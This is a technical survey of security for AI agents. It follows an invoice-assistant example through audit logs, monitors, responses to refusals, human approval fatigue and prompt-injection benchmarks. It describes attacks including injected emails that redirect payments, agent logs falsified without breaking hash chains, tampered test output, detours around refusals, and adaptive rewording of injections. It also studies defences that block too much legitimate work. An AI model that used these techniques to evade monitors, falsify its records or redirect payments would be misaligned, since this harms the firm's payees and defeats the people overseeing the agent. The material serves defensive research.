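Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explain the difference with an invented case. A firm's agent emails documents, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". To make that checkable, they narrow it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. A signed-in person must have approved the recipient and the attachment before each one went out. Three records bear on this claim, each with a different writer:

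- the agent's own log
- the log of the authorisation server, which records approvals
- the log of the mail gateway, which every outgoing email has to pass

The verdict depends on which records exist and whether they agree.

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | The claim is undecidable, because a configuration doesn't record what the agent sent |
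| All three records agree on one email, approved at 10:02:11 and delivered at 10:02:15 | That email complied, but the others still need checking |
| The agent's log has a click on "confirm" in its chat window, the gateway delivered the email, and the server's complete log has no approval | The email broke the policy, which contradicts the claim |
| The agent's log names no approval, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for that email |
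| The agent's signed and chained log is valid and has three emails, but the gateway has four | Undecidable for the fourth, because a person may have used the same account |

One clear exception contradicts the claim that every email was approved, but supporting the claim requires evidence about every email sent. Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's own log can never provide that evidence. An agent that sent three approved emails could have the same log as one that also sent an unapproved email and didn't record it. Any rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case, so a reliable rule can never return it. Signatures and checkpoints don't change this, because the unrecorded email affects neither.

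The proof assumes that some records, such as the gateway's, are accurate and outside the control of the team that runs the agent. By the same proof, the fourth row isn't a violation, because the missing approval may have been in the lost log. An auditor should report the loss as a record-keeping fault.

### Comparing the log with an outside record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of the coding agent Aider and then made Aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain was valid in all 28 runs, so it revealed none of the false records, while a separate log outside the agent's software revealed all of them.

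The first result follows from how a hash chain works, since the software computed the fingerprints after it had falsified the content. For the outside log, a proxy recorded every message between the agent's software and the model, while another process recorded the programs that ran and the files that changed. The researchers then compared this log with the agent's own. Anything found only in the outside log had been omitted from the agent's log, and anything found only in the agent's log had been invented or altered.

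In a stricter test, with the comparison rules fixed before the agents ran, the method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Careful reading did much worse on a comparable set. The most cautious of three language models flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

Logs also lose entries by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, it rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Faults of this kind left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 runs with one model. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

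An outside log can also miss tampering. In 14 runs, the researchers changed test output before it reached either the model or the agent's log, so that failed tests appeared to have passed. The messages to the model then contained the same false results as the agent's log. The process record still had the true exit codes, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. The experiments covered five coding agents on tasks of up to seven minutes, so they don't show how well the comparison would work for payments.

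The invoice firm's bank statement is already an outside record of its payments. The bookkeeper can compare the statement with the monitor's log to find payments that appear in only one of them.

| Monitor's log | Bank statement | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Payment completed | Same payment | Nothing, the records agree |
| No entry | A payment | A route around the monitor, a payment by hand, or a missing entry |
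| Payment refused | The same payment | A gateway that records refusals without enforcing them, or another route |
| Payment completed | No payment | A false entry, or a payment that the bank hasn't processed yet |
| Intention without a result | Either | The outcome, which the bookkeeper can now settle |

The comparison has to include accounts and amounts, because a count of payments would match even if one had gone to the wrong account. A bank statement covers only payments, so the firm would need the mail server's log to check emails.

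### What logging costs

aiAuthZ, PunkGo and Agent Flight Recorder build their logs differently.

| | aiAuthZ | PunkGo | Agent Flight Recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Hash chain | Merkle tree | Hash chain, with a Merkle tree for every 100 entries |
| Refused calls | Recorded | Not recorded | Recorded |
| Typical time | At most 0.03 ms, including the policy decision | 0.7 to 1.3 ms | 0.048 ms |
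| Outside checkpoint | The operator has to store one | The user has to publish one | Public blockchain |

The times aren't directly comparable, because saving data to disk accounts for most of PunkGo's time, while the other two figures are probably too short to include waiting for a disk to confirm each entry. A monitor that logs a call before it runs has to wait for that confirmation, or a power failure could erase the entry after the payment has gone out. About a millisecond is therefore the more realistic figure.

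PunkGo handles about 400 actions a second, far more than the invoice firm needs. Agent Flight Recorder's entries take 512 bytes each, compared with 272 for a plain log, so 100,000 entries need about 51 megabytes. Every hundredth entry takes longer, about 30 milliseconds, because the program has to build a tree and prepare the checkpoint, although a finished product could do this work in the background.

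All three designs assume that the logging program can be trusted. Zhang states that PunkGo does not protect against a user with full control of the computer, who could stop the program and rebuild its records.

### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

An audit log collects personal data, such as names, email addresses and bank details, and the firm may have to delete some of it. Removing an entry would break the chain. aiAuthZ lets the firm delete a call's encrypted contents without doing so, because each entry's fingerprint covers the decision and a hash of the contents, but not the encrypted contents. After the retention period, the system clears the contents, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry to record the deletion. The chain still passes verification, and an auditor can confirm that the monitor refused a call at 10:00:06 but can't read what the call contained.

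The hash that remains may still reveal the erased contents. For example, there are only ten billion ten-digit account numbers, and a computer can quickly hash them all to find the one that matches. To prevent this, developers can add a long random value to the contents before hashing, then erase both together.

Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each entry's contents with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three entries can receive three keys and read nothing else. Deleting an entry's key doesn't erase the data, because the software can derive that key again from a key for the whole batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the operator must destroy or replace the batch key. The batch key is derived from a master secret, so anyone who still has that secret could recreate it. The researchers don't claim that this kind of erasure always satisfies European data protection law.

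Zhao and colleagues advise limiting the outside record too, by keeping only the fields needed to settle the claim and restricting who can read them and for how long.

### What the law and draft standards require

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to systems whose uses Annex III lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

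Older sources, including *Right to History*, give 2 August 2026 as the starting date. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it, as White & Case report in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. Zhang says that Article 19 of the Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months.

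Annex III lists recruitment but not paying invoices, so these duties could apply to an agent that screens CVs but probably don't apply to the invoice assistant. Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or outside checkpoints, and it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. More detailed standards were still being prepared in September 2026, when the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval.

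*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that a record of inputs, outputs and tool calls isn't enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. Many failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from poor oversight, and a list of tool calls wouldn't show either.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a draft specifically for AI agents, titled AI Identity Management System (AIMS). It grew out of a proposal by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. An IETF working group published the first version under the new name in September 2026. The draft is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

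According to Zhao and colleagues, AIMS requires audit records to be tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did and under what authority. Its seven minimum fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect. A log could meet this minimum without showing which account the assistant had paid, so the firm should also record those arguments.

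## What to do after a refusal

When the monitor refuses the €940 payment to the attacker's account, the money is safe, but the assistant is still running and will choose another action. The firm can respond in five ways, and it can combine them.

| Response | In its favour | Main risk | The refused €940 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the task | The agent can't try anything else | A false alarm ends legitimate work | Every other invoice in the inbox waits |
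| Return a reason | An honest agent can correct a mistake | The reason may reveal protected facts | "The account doesn't match the supplier's record" |
| Offer a permitted alternative | The task can still finish | A careless suggestion can undo the refusal | Hold this invoice and go on to the next |
| Ask a person | A person can establish facts that the monitor lacks | People approve too easily | The bookkeeper phones the paper merchant |
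| Reduce the agent's authority | It limits what a hijacked agent can do next | False alarms can disable an honest agent | The assistant can't make payments for a while |

For this payment, the firm should hold the invoice, alert the bookkeeper and let the assistant continue with the other invoices. The alert should come from the monitor, because the assistant has just read the attacker's email and may repeat the email's claims.

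Stopping is the simplest response to a refusal, but then every false alarm ends the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a compromise for a coding agent whose calls are judged by a language model. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path without working around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the system stops and asks a person, or ends the process if nobody is there. The judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a sample of real traffic. At that rate, an agent making only harmless calls would reach 20 refusals after about 5,000 calls, and would only have to retry after each earlier one.

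### How much to explain

*Sapien* (2026), a policy engine, returns the argument that failed and the source code of the rule it failed. This can help an agent find another permitted route when the policy is too strict, or return to the user's task after an injection has misled it. The invoice assistant could correct a mistyped order number if it were told that the order number was the problem.

Telling an agent how to continue after a refusal is riskier than telling it why the call was refused. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) found that such a suggestion can lead an honest agent to produce the refused result another way. The paper recommends offering suggestions only for technical faults, and having the monitor record the refused effect as well as the refused call. For the invoice firm, that means blocking payments to the attacker's account through any tool.

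The reason given for a refusal can also reveal too much. If the monitor gave the correct account number, the assistant might include it in a reply to the merchant's mailbox, which the attacker can read. Even a refusal without a reason reveals something. Chinaei (2026) points out in *Causality Laundering* that refusing access to a record can confirm that the record exists, and that a series of refusals can reveal more than any one of them. If the agent later passes on what it learned from refusals, ordinary label tracking may miss it, because the agent never read any protected data.

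The firm can reduce the leak by explaining refusals only in terms of data the assistant may already read. The assistant has access to the supplier list, so telling it that the account doesn't match the list reveals nothing new. The full explanation can go to the bookkeeper and the log.

Chinaei's defence, the Agentic Reference Monitor, treats a refusal as an event that may influence what follows. It works in three steps.

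1. The monitor records the refused call in a graph of the agent's calls and data.
2. It links the refusal to the agent's next tool call. Nobody can observe whether the refusal really influenced the model, so the monitor assumes that it did.
3. It refuses any call that it can trace back to a refusal through such a link.

Chinaei tested this on three hand-built attack scenarios, only one of which involved information from a refusal. The monitor blocked all three, while a simpler version that only checked whether values had appeared earlier blocked none. Each decision took less than a millisecond. The code also had 45 unit tests, but no test used a live model or measured false alarms.

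False alarms could be a serious problem. The published algorithm checks every call and records each refusal as a new one. Taken literally, it would let one refusal block the next call and, in turn, every call after that, including any message telling the bookkeeper about the problem. The firm could check only messages leaving the firm, but the automatic link reaches only the next call, and Chinaei acknowledges that the method can miss later influence.

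### Approval for one call or for a session

Suppose the paper merchant adds a genuine €5 delivery charge to a €90 order. The monitor refuses the €95 payment under the payment rule because it exceeds the order price, and refers it to the bookkeeper.

In APPA, Kravchenko and colleagues tie each approval to one exact call, and the monitor uses up the approval in the same step that sends the call. If the assistant changed the amount to €195, it would need a new approval.

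A session approval would instead let the assistant exceed the paper merchant's order prices for the rest of the day. This saves the bookkeeper some clicks, but the same exception would cover an inflated invoice from an attacker that afternoon. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" choices silently widen what a system trusts.

Such choices are common. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex offer both one-off approvals and broader ones that last for a session or longer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105.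 Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, 31 involved prompts that didn't make the effect clear, and some involved both.

### How carefully people review

The most direct evidence on approval fatigue comes from Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, who worked with a coding agent without knowing which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

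The fall is consistent with fatigue, but most testers approved the command even when they had seen few prompts, so reducing the number of prompts would not by itself make people reliable reviewers. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with its model-based judge, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

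Field data show a similar trend over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written code. Approval rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But the AI-written code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

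Standing rules reduce the number of prompts, but they may not improve users' decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that sometimes exceeded its task. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the excess actions. Those who first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but their block rate was about 20 percentage points lower. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the excess actions they were asked about.

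What the prompt shows also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt about the last step doesn't reveal the violation. The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions.

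| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments too | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The advantage of the last prompt over the full log is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last prompt, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than a bookkeeper who sees one fraud a year. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, too few to test fatigue.

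For the refused payment, the best option would be to omit the approve button. The bookkeeper would phone the merchant and, if the change of account were genuine, correct the supplier list. The payment would then pass the ordinary rule. This takes longer than a click, but suppliers rarely change banks. If the firm kept the button, the prompt would need to state that the account isn't the merchant's account on record and that the new number came from an email. A prompt reading only "Pay the paper merchant €940?" would be the worst choice, because it leaves out both facts.

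### A score that falls with each refusal

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's AGENTCAP reduces an agent's authority automatically. Each agent has a trust score between 0 and 1, which changes after every outcome:

```
normal outcome:  new score = score + 0.01 × (1 − score)
anomaly:         new score = score × (1 − 0.3)
```

Every refusal counts as an anomaly, as does any completed call that the surrounding software marks as anomalous. An agent starts at 0.8, and three anomalies in a row have these effects under the default settings and the sample banking policy.

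| Anomalies | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | The agent may make payments, which require at least 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.560 | It can't get a new payment token |
| 2 | 0.392 | It loses all permissions to change data |
| 3 | 0.274 | It loses all permissions and goes into a sandbox |

Recovery is much slower. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. After two anomalies the gap is 0.608, and it has to shrink to 0.2 before the agent can pay again:

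```
0.608 × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.2,  so n ≥ 110.6
```

The agent therefore needs 111 normal outcomes in a row. After one anomaly it needs 79, so an invoice assistant that makes 20 successful calls a day could not pay anyone for about four working days.

The score can also make a false alarm worse. Suppose the monitor wrongly refuses one payment, and the assistant then tries to pay two legitimate invoices. The monitor refuses the first because the score is 0.560, and this refusal lowers the score to 0.392. It refuses the second for the same reason, and the assistant ends up in the sandbox. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe no way to recover. Even if refusals didn't lead to further refusals, the long-run average score would fall below 0.8 if more than one outcome in 121 were an anomaly.

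The score probably doesn't measure trustworthiness. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of anything. The formula treats a mistyped order number and a payment to an attacker as equally serious, and an agent can regain the right to make payments by doing 111 routine reads. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings, agents went into the sandbox after one to ten anomalies. One legitimate request in each trial still went through, but that doesn't show what happens when false alarms accumulate.

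Without evidence that low-scoring agents go on to attempt more forbidden calls than high-scoring ones, the score is a count of recent refusals with adjustable weights. The invoice firm would do better with a simple rule, such as pausing payments and alerting the bookkeeper after three refusals in an hour. The bookkeeper could understand that rule and lift the pause.

### Authority that only shrinks within a task

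Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a 2026 design from the internet company Cloudflare, proposes reducing authority without a score. The policy lists protected events, such as reading confidential data, and the permissions each event removes. Within a task, permissions can only shrink. Even a person can't restore a removed permission, so work that needs it must start as a newly authorised task.

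Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night. It may also open support cases with the processor and post a summary to the finance team.

1. The agent requests the report. The software around it holds back the reply, because the policy classes the report as protected.
2. The system removes access to the processor and to support cases. It keeps the two ledger reads and the summary, which can contain only a status and totals.
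3. Once every enforcement point has confirmed the change, the agent receives the report.
4. A ledger entry contains hidden instructions to attach the account history to a support case. The agent tries, and the system refuses, although the agent had that permission when the task began.

The reduction in permissions depends on what the agent has read, so it takes effect before the agent misbehaves, whereas AGENTCAP's score falls only after an anomaly. An auditor can also see in advance which permissions each event removes. But a broad rule blocks harmless work, including a genuine support case in this example. Silverlock suggests using such refusals to improve the permissions for future tasks, with a person reviewing each change. The design comes without test results, so the amount of lost work is unknown.

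The invoice assistant would lose little if each email were a separate task. Opening the paper merchant's email could remove the assistant's right to write to anyone outside the firm but leave payments under the ordinary rule. The timber merchant's invoice would start a new task with full permissions. Restarting the first task wouldn't help the attacker, because data carried into a new task keep their classification, so the restarted task would begin with the reduced permissions.

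## Testing the system and reading what still gets through

Most of these responses begin with a refusal, so they can't help with a call that the monitor wrongly allows. The firm has to find such calls by testing. It should test the monitor alone first, because those tests are quick and give the same result every time. Tests with a model are slower, and they miss a fault if the model never sends the call that would expose it.

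### A test plan in order

The firm can run these tests on a copy of the system connected to a dummy payment service.

| Step | Test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rules | Break each condition of the payment rule in turn, then satisfy them all | The expected line refuses each bad call, and the good call passes |
| 2. Malformed arguments | Disguise forbidden calls, for example by sending a list of two accounts or an amount as text | The monitor refuses them all |
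| 3. Concurrent calls | Send three payments of €250 at the same moment with €300 left | Exactly one passes |
| 4. Revoked tokens | Present revoked, expired and used tokens, and revoke one after scheduling a payment | No money moves |
| 5. Log omissions | Delete an entry, crash the gateway just after it sends a payment, and make a payment by another route | The chain, the search for open intentions and the bank statement each reveal one fault |
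| 6. Whole tasks | Process a set of old invoices with and without planted attacks | The right suppliers get paid, and the attacker achieves nothing |

Step 1 should include a check that crashes, to confirm that the monitor fails closed, meaning that it blocks the call. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) built checks for an airline agent that allow the call when a check crashes. This avoids false refusals in an experiment but would be unsafe for payments.

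The rules must also allow legitimate work. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that uses a model to turn a written policy into fixed rules. The model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that also blocked the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no user could authenticate. With the compiler's checks switched off, eight of 14 airline rules and three of five retail rules could not work.

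Some rules look sound but block too much. Yu and colleagues find them by replaying recorded runs through the new rules without executing any tools. One rule for a telecoms agent would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The invoice firm can replay last month's approved payments the same way.

Step 2 needs its own tests because ordinary attacks rarely disguise their arguments. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) tried 33 harmful variants on four monitors. A list of permitted tools let 27 through, simple argument checks 18, hardened argument checks 6, and permissions tied to the task 1. But when two small Qwen models faced a fixed set of attacks, the simple and hardened checks let through almost the same share: 10% and 9% on one model, and 21% and 22% on the other. The models didn't vary the format of their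 arguments, so these whole-task tests didn't reveal that the simple checks were weaker.

### What AgentDojo and InjecAgent count

Many of the earlier results used AgentDojo, a benchmark that runs an agent in a simulated environment with working tools for banking, travel, Slack and office work. Version 1.2.2 combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 949 attacked cases. After a run, the benchmark normally checks the state of the environment to determine whether the agent accomplished the user's task, the attacker's goal, both or neither.

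InjecAgent has 1,054 test cases, each involving either direct harm, such as an unwanted action, or data theft. It gives the agent prepared inputs instead of letting it work through a whole task. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's action.

A low attack success rate means little by itself, so test results should also include the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack and the share it completes under attack.

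The benchmark can also count a blocked attack as a success. With Llama-3.3-70B on the Slack tasks, AgentDojo counted 10.5% of attacks against NOMOS as successful, but NOMOS had blocked every malicious call in all 11 of those runs. AgentDojo scores the attack in those runs by the calls the agent issued, even if they had no effect.

A benchmark can also make the worse error of missing an attack that did harm. AgentDojo counted no successful attacks in 288 runs of its banking tasks with NOMOS. But in eight of those runs, an injection made the agent send money to people the user had paid before. The benchmark didn't count these payments because the attacker's goal named a different account. With Llama, the agent made four such payments of $10,000 each in a task where the user had only asked a question. A firm that tests its own assistant should therefore compare the final state with the expected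 one and investigate every difference.

### AGENTCAP's results

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran AGENTCAP on both benchmarks with two models. Each cell gives the result without AGENTCAP, then with it.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Change in clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | −3.1 points |
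| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% | −3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 69.92% | −2.0 points |

Each condition ran only once, so chance could explain small differences such as the 1.3-point rise in GPT-4o's task completion under attack. The InjecAgent figures for clean tasks come from just 51 cases, built from the benchmark's 17 user tasks. Every timed operation had a median time below 0.2 milliseconds.

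On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent had about the same attack success rate as AGENTCAP but completed fewer tasks, with 68.0% of clean tasks against AGENTCAP's 78.4% and 59.6% of tasks under attack against 74.9%. The comparison isn't entirely even, because a model wrote Progent's policies during the runs, while Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AGENTCAP's from the benchmark's tool and task descriptions. They finalized those policies before testing and included no rules against particular attack texts. A firm would need to put similar work into its own policy to expect similar results.

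### PACE and what its parts contribute

PACE, from October 2026, has three parts. Path confinement blocks a call if the call could let untrusted or protected data reach a harmful effect. Effect verification compares what the call would do with permissions derived from the user's request, and can restore a call that path confinement blocked. Boundary adaptation adjusts calls at execution to avoid needless refusals.

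Li and colleagues compared PACE with published defences on eight benchmarks and three models, which gave 79 combinations of model and attack type. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of them and tied for the lowest in 14. It reduced task completion by at most 2.9 percentage points on the full benchmarks. But on a harder version of InjecAgent, 30.8% of attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna with PACE, compared with 50.5% without a defence.

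To separate the effects of the parts, they ran all eight combinations on 1,167 cases with a Qwen model, and the table gives six of them. PASB is another attack benchmark, and MCPTox hides attacks in tool descriptions.

| Parts switched on | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | PASB attacks that succeeded | MCPTox requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 41.4% | 42.2% |
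| Path confinement | 0.0% | 13.6% | 31.0% | 78.4% |
| Effect verification | 0.0% | 64.6% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Boundary adaptation | 33.3% | 76.8% | 41.4% | 0.8% |
| Effect verification and boundary adaptation | 0.0% | 66.2% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| All three | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

Li and colleagues credit effect verification with most of the security and boundary adaptation with preventing blanket refusals. Path confinement alone stopped the AgentDojo attacks, but it also kept the agent from doing most of its work. Adding it to the other two parts made little difference in these columns.

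The measured loss in task completion also depends heavily on which tasks are tested. On the ablation's sample of AgentDyn tasks, the complete system cut completion from 66.7% to 33.3%, a much larger drop than on the full benchmark.

PACE's mathematical guarantees cover a different version of the system from the one tested, so they don't automatically apply to these results. The covered version always keeps the separation that path confinement requires and rechecks the final call. The tested version can restore a blocked call, which may remove that separation, and can run a repaired call without rechecking it. Auditors should always check whether the proof covers the version that was tested.

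### When checks help the task

AGENTCAP and PACE usually reduce utility somewhat, but Reddy and colleagues found a case where checks raised it. They tested an airline agent whose tools carried out any well-formed request, even one that broke the airline's policy. In 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

Four deterministic checks raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%. Repeating the test with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. On the 26 tasks where a check refused something, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, the change was small enough to be due to chance. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test.

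Most of the correct refusals came from the rule on cancelling bookings, which refused 161 calls, all correctly when compared with the benchmark's reference solutions. The rule on baggage refused 42 calls, but 40 of those calls were legitimate. Both rules are deterministic, which makes their decisions consistent but doesn't guarantee that they are correct. The firm should therefore count correct and incorrect refusals separately for each line of its payment rule.

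Checks improve task completion when the tools accept forbidden actions, the agent often attempts them, and such an action spoils the task. Reddy and colleagues found no such benefit with retail tools that already refused invalid requests. Success was 62.5% without their checks and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be chance. A weaker model may gain more because it makes more mistakes. In Aljumaily and colleagues' tests, the smaller Qwen model completed 50% of clean tasks without a monitor and 71% with permissions tied to the task, which blocked the model's own unauthorised calls.

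Fixed rules reduce utility most when legitimate work depends on details that the agent has to find by reading. NOMOS refuses many actions on targets that the user didn't name. It lowered clean task completion by 5 percentage points on AgentDojo's travel tasks, 8 on banking, 23 on office work and 76 on Slack. The invoice assistant avoids most of this loss because it can look up accounts and prices in the firm's records.

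### How to read a zero

Finding no successful attacks in a test doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of none succeeding in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give such a clean result only 5% of the time:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,  so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n
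```

| Trials with no successful attack | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 949 | 0.32% |

AGENTCAP's zero on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 is therefore compatible with attacks succeeding about three times in a thousand, if the 949 cases are independent.

The 949 cases are not independent, because the benchmark pairs each task with each goal within a group of tools. For example, 16 banking tasks and nine goals give 144 cases. The full set contains only 35 different goals, and the standard attack presents them all in the same fixed wording. InjecAgent's 1,054 cases likewise come from combining 17 user tasks with 62 attacks. If the 35 goals are treated as the sample, zero successful attacks would leave a success rate of up to 8.2% plausible, and even that figure assumes the goals are a random selection of what attackers want.

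Deterministic rules make the cases even less independent. Yu and colleagues point out that seven of the nine banking goals depend on who receives the money, so a correct rule about recipients stops all seven, but one gap in it could let them all through. Rerunning the same cases adds little because the rule returns the same decision for the same call, so repeats mainly measure variation in the model.

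A test can also show zero successful attacks because the model never attempted a forbidden call. In 122 of the 288 banking runs with NOMOS, the agent sent a call carrying the attacker's account or password, and NOMOS refused it every time. Only those 122 runs tested the monitor, so the highest plausible rate at which it lets attacks through is 2.4%, not 1.0%. The firm should report how many attacks it ran, how many led to a forbidden call and how many of those calls took effect.

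### Attackers who adapt

Fixed attacks can't show how a defence performs against an attacker who learns from failures. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each injection over six rounds, told only whether each attempt had succeeded. They tested ten defences, including these four with GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
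| PIGuard | Detects and filters injections | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Removes injections from data | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Detects and filters injections | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions, with a model judging instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

CaMeL and ROPE held up better. Both track where data comes from, and rewording an injection doesn't change its source. CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in task completion when there was no attack.

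Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the user's request is vague. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. The rates for two groups of more precise requests were 63.9% and 43.3%. The firm's tests should therefore include vague requests such as "deal with this morning's emails".

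*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Progent's policy-writing model would permit malicious actions disguised as necessary, pre-authorised steps. Averaged over three runs with a small Qwen model, Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the disguised attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The disguise probably made the agent less likely to obey, so the attack may have been weak. Progent also reduced task completion under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

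Li and colleagues tested PACE by searching for successful attacks on 30 AgentDojo cases, with up to 50 attempts per case. They succeeded in 21 cases without PACE and in none with it. The two-sided 95% interval for the success rate with PACE still extends to 11.4%, and the test included only attack goals that required an action outside the user's authority.

An attacker who knows the policy would do better to cause harm using only permitted actions. Narisetty and colleagues leave this test to future work, but Aljumaily and colleagues provide some evidence. They estimated how often the best of their fixed attacks would succeed after ten attempts. With a warning in the prompt, 91% of attacks succeeded on one model and 85% on the other, while with permissions tied to the task, 8% succeeded on both. That 8% is one task out of 13, in which the agent was allowed to write a pressure report and the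 attacker made it write a false one. More attempts couldn't get past the monitor on the other 12 tasks.

The invoice firm can run its own version of this test. It should give the testers the full payment rule and ask what damage they can do without breaking it. They would soon try invoices for real orders that haven't arrived, which the rule catches only if it includes the warehouse check.

### What still gets through

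The remaining harm falls into seven groups, and each needs a different safeguard alongside the monitor.

| What gets through | In the invoice firm | Complementary safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| False or harmful text to the user | The assistant tells the bookkeeper that a merchant has changed banks | Link the summary to the original email, and confirm changes by phone |
| Unbound arguments | An attacker sets a currency that no rule checks | Refuse any argument that the rule doesn't cover |
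| Missing labels | An account number arrives in a field that nobody labelled | Treat unlabelled data as untrusted |
| Permitted actions with bad content | An email to an approved supplier contains a link to a fake login page | Have a person review outgoing text that untrusted data influenced |
| Harm spread over sessions | The assistant saves an attacker's note and acts on it next week | Store labels with saved data, and review activity over longer periods |
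| Side channels | The order of payments reveals a confidential figure | Release payments in a fixed order |
| Faults in the trusted base | The supplier list contains the wrong account | Restrict editing, and have the payment service check payees independently |

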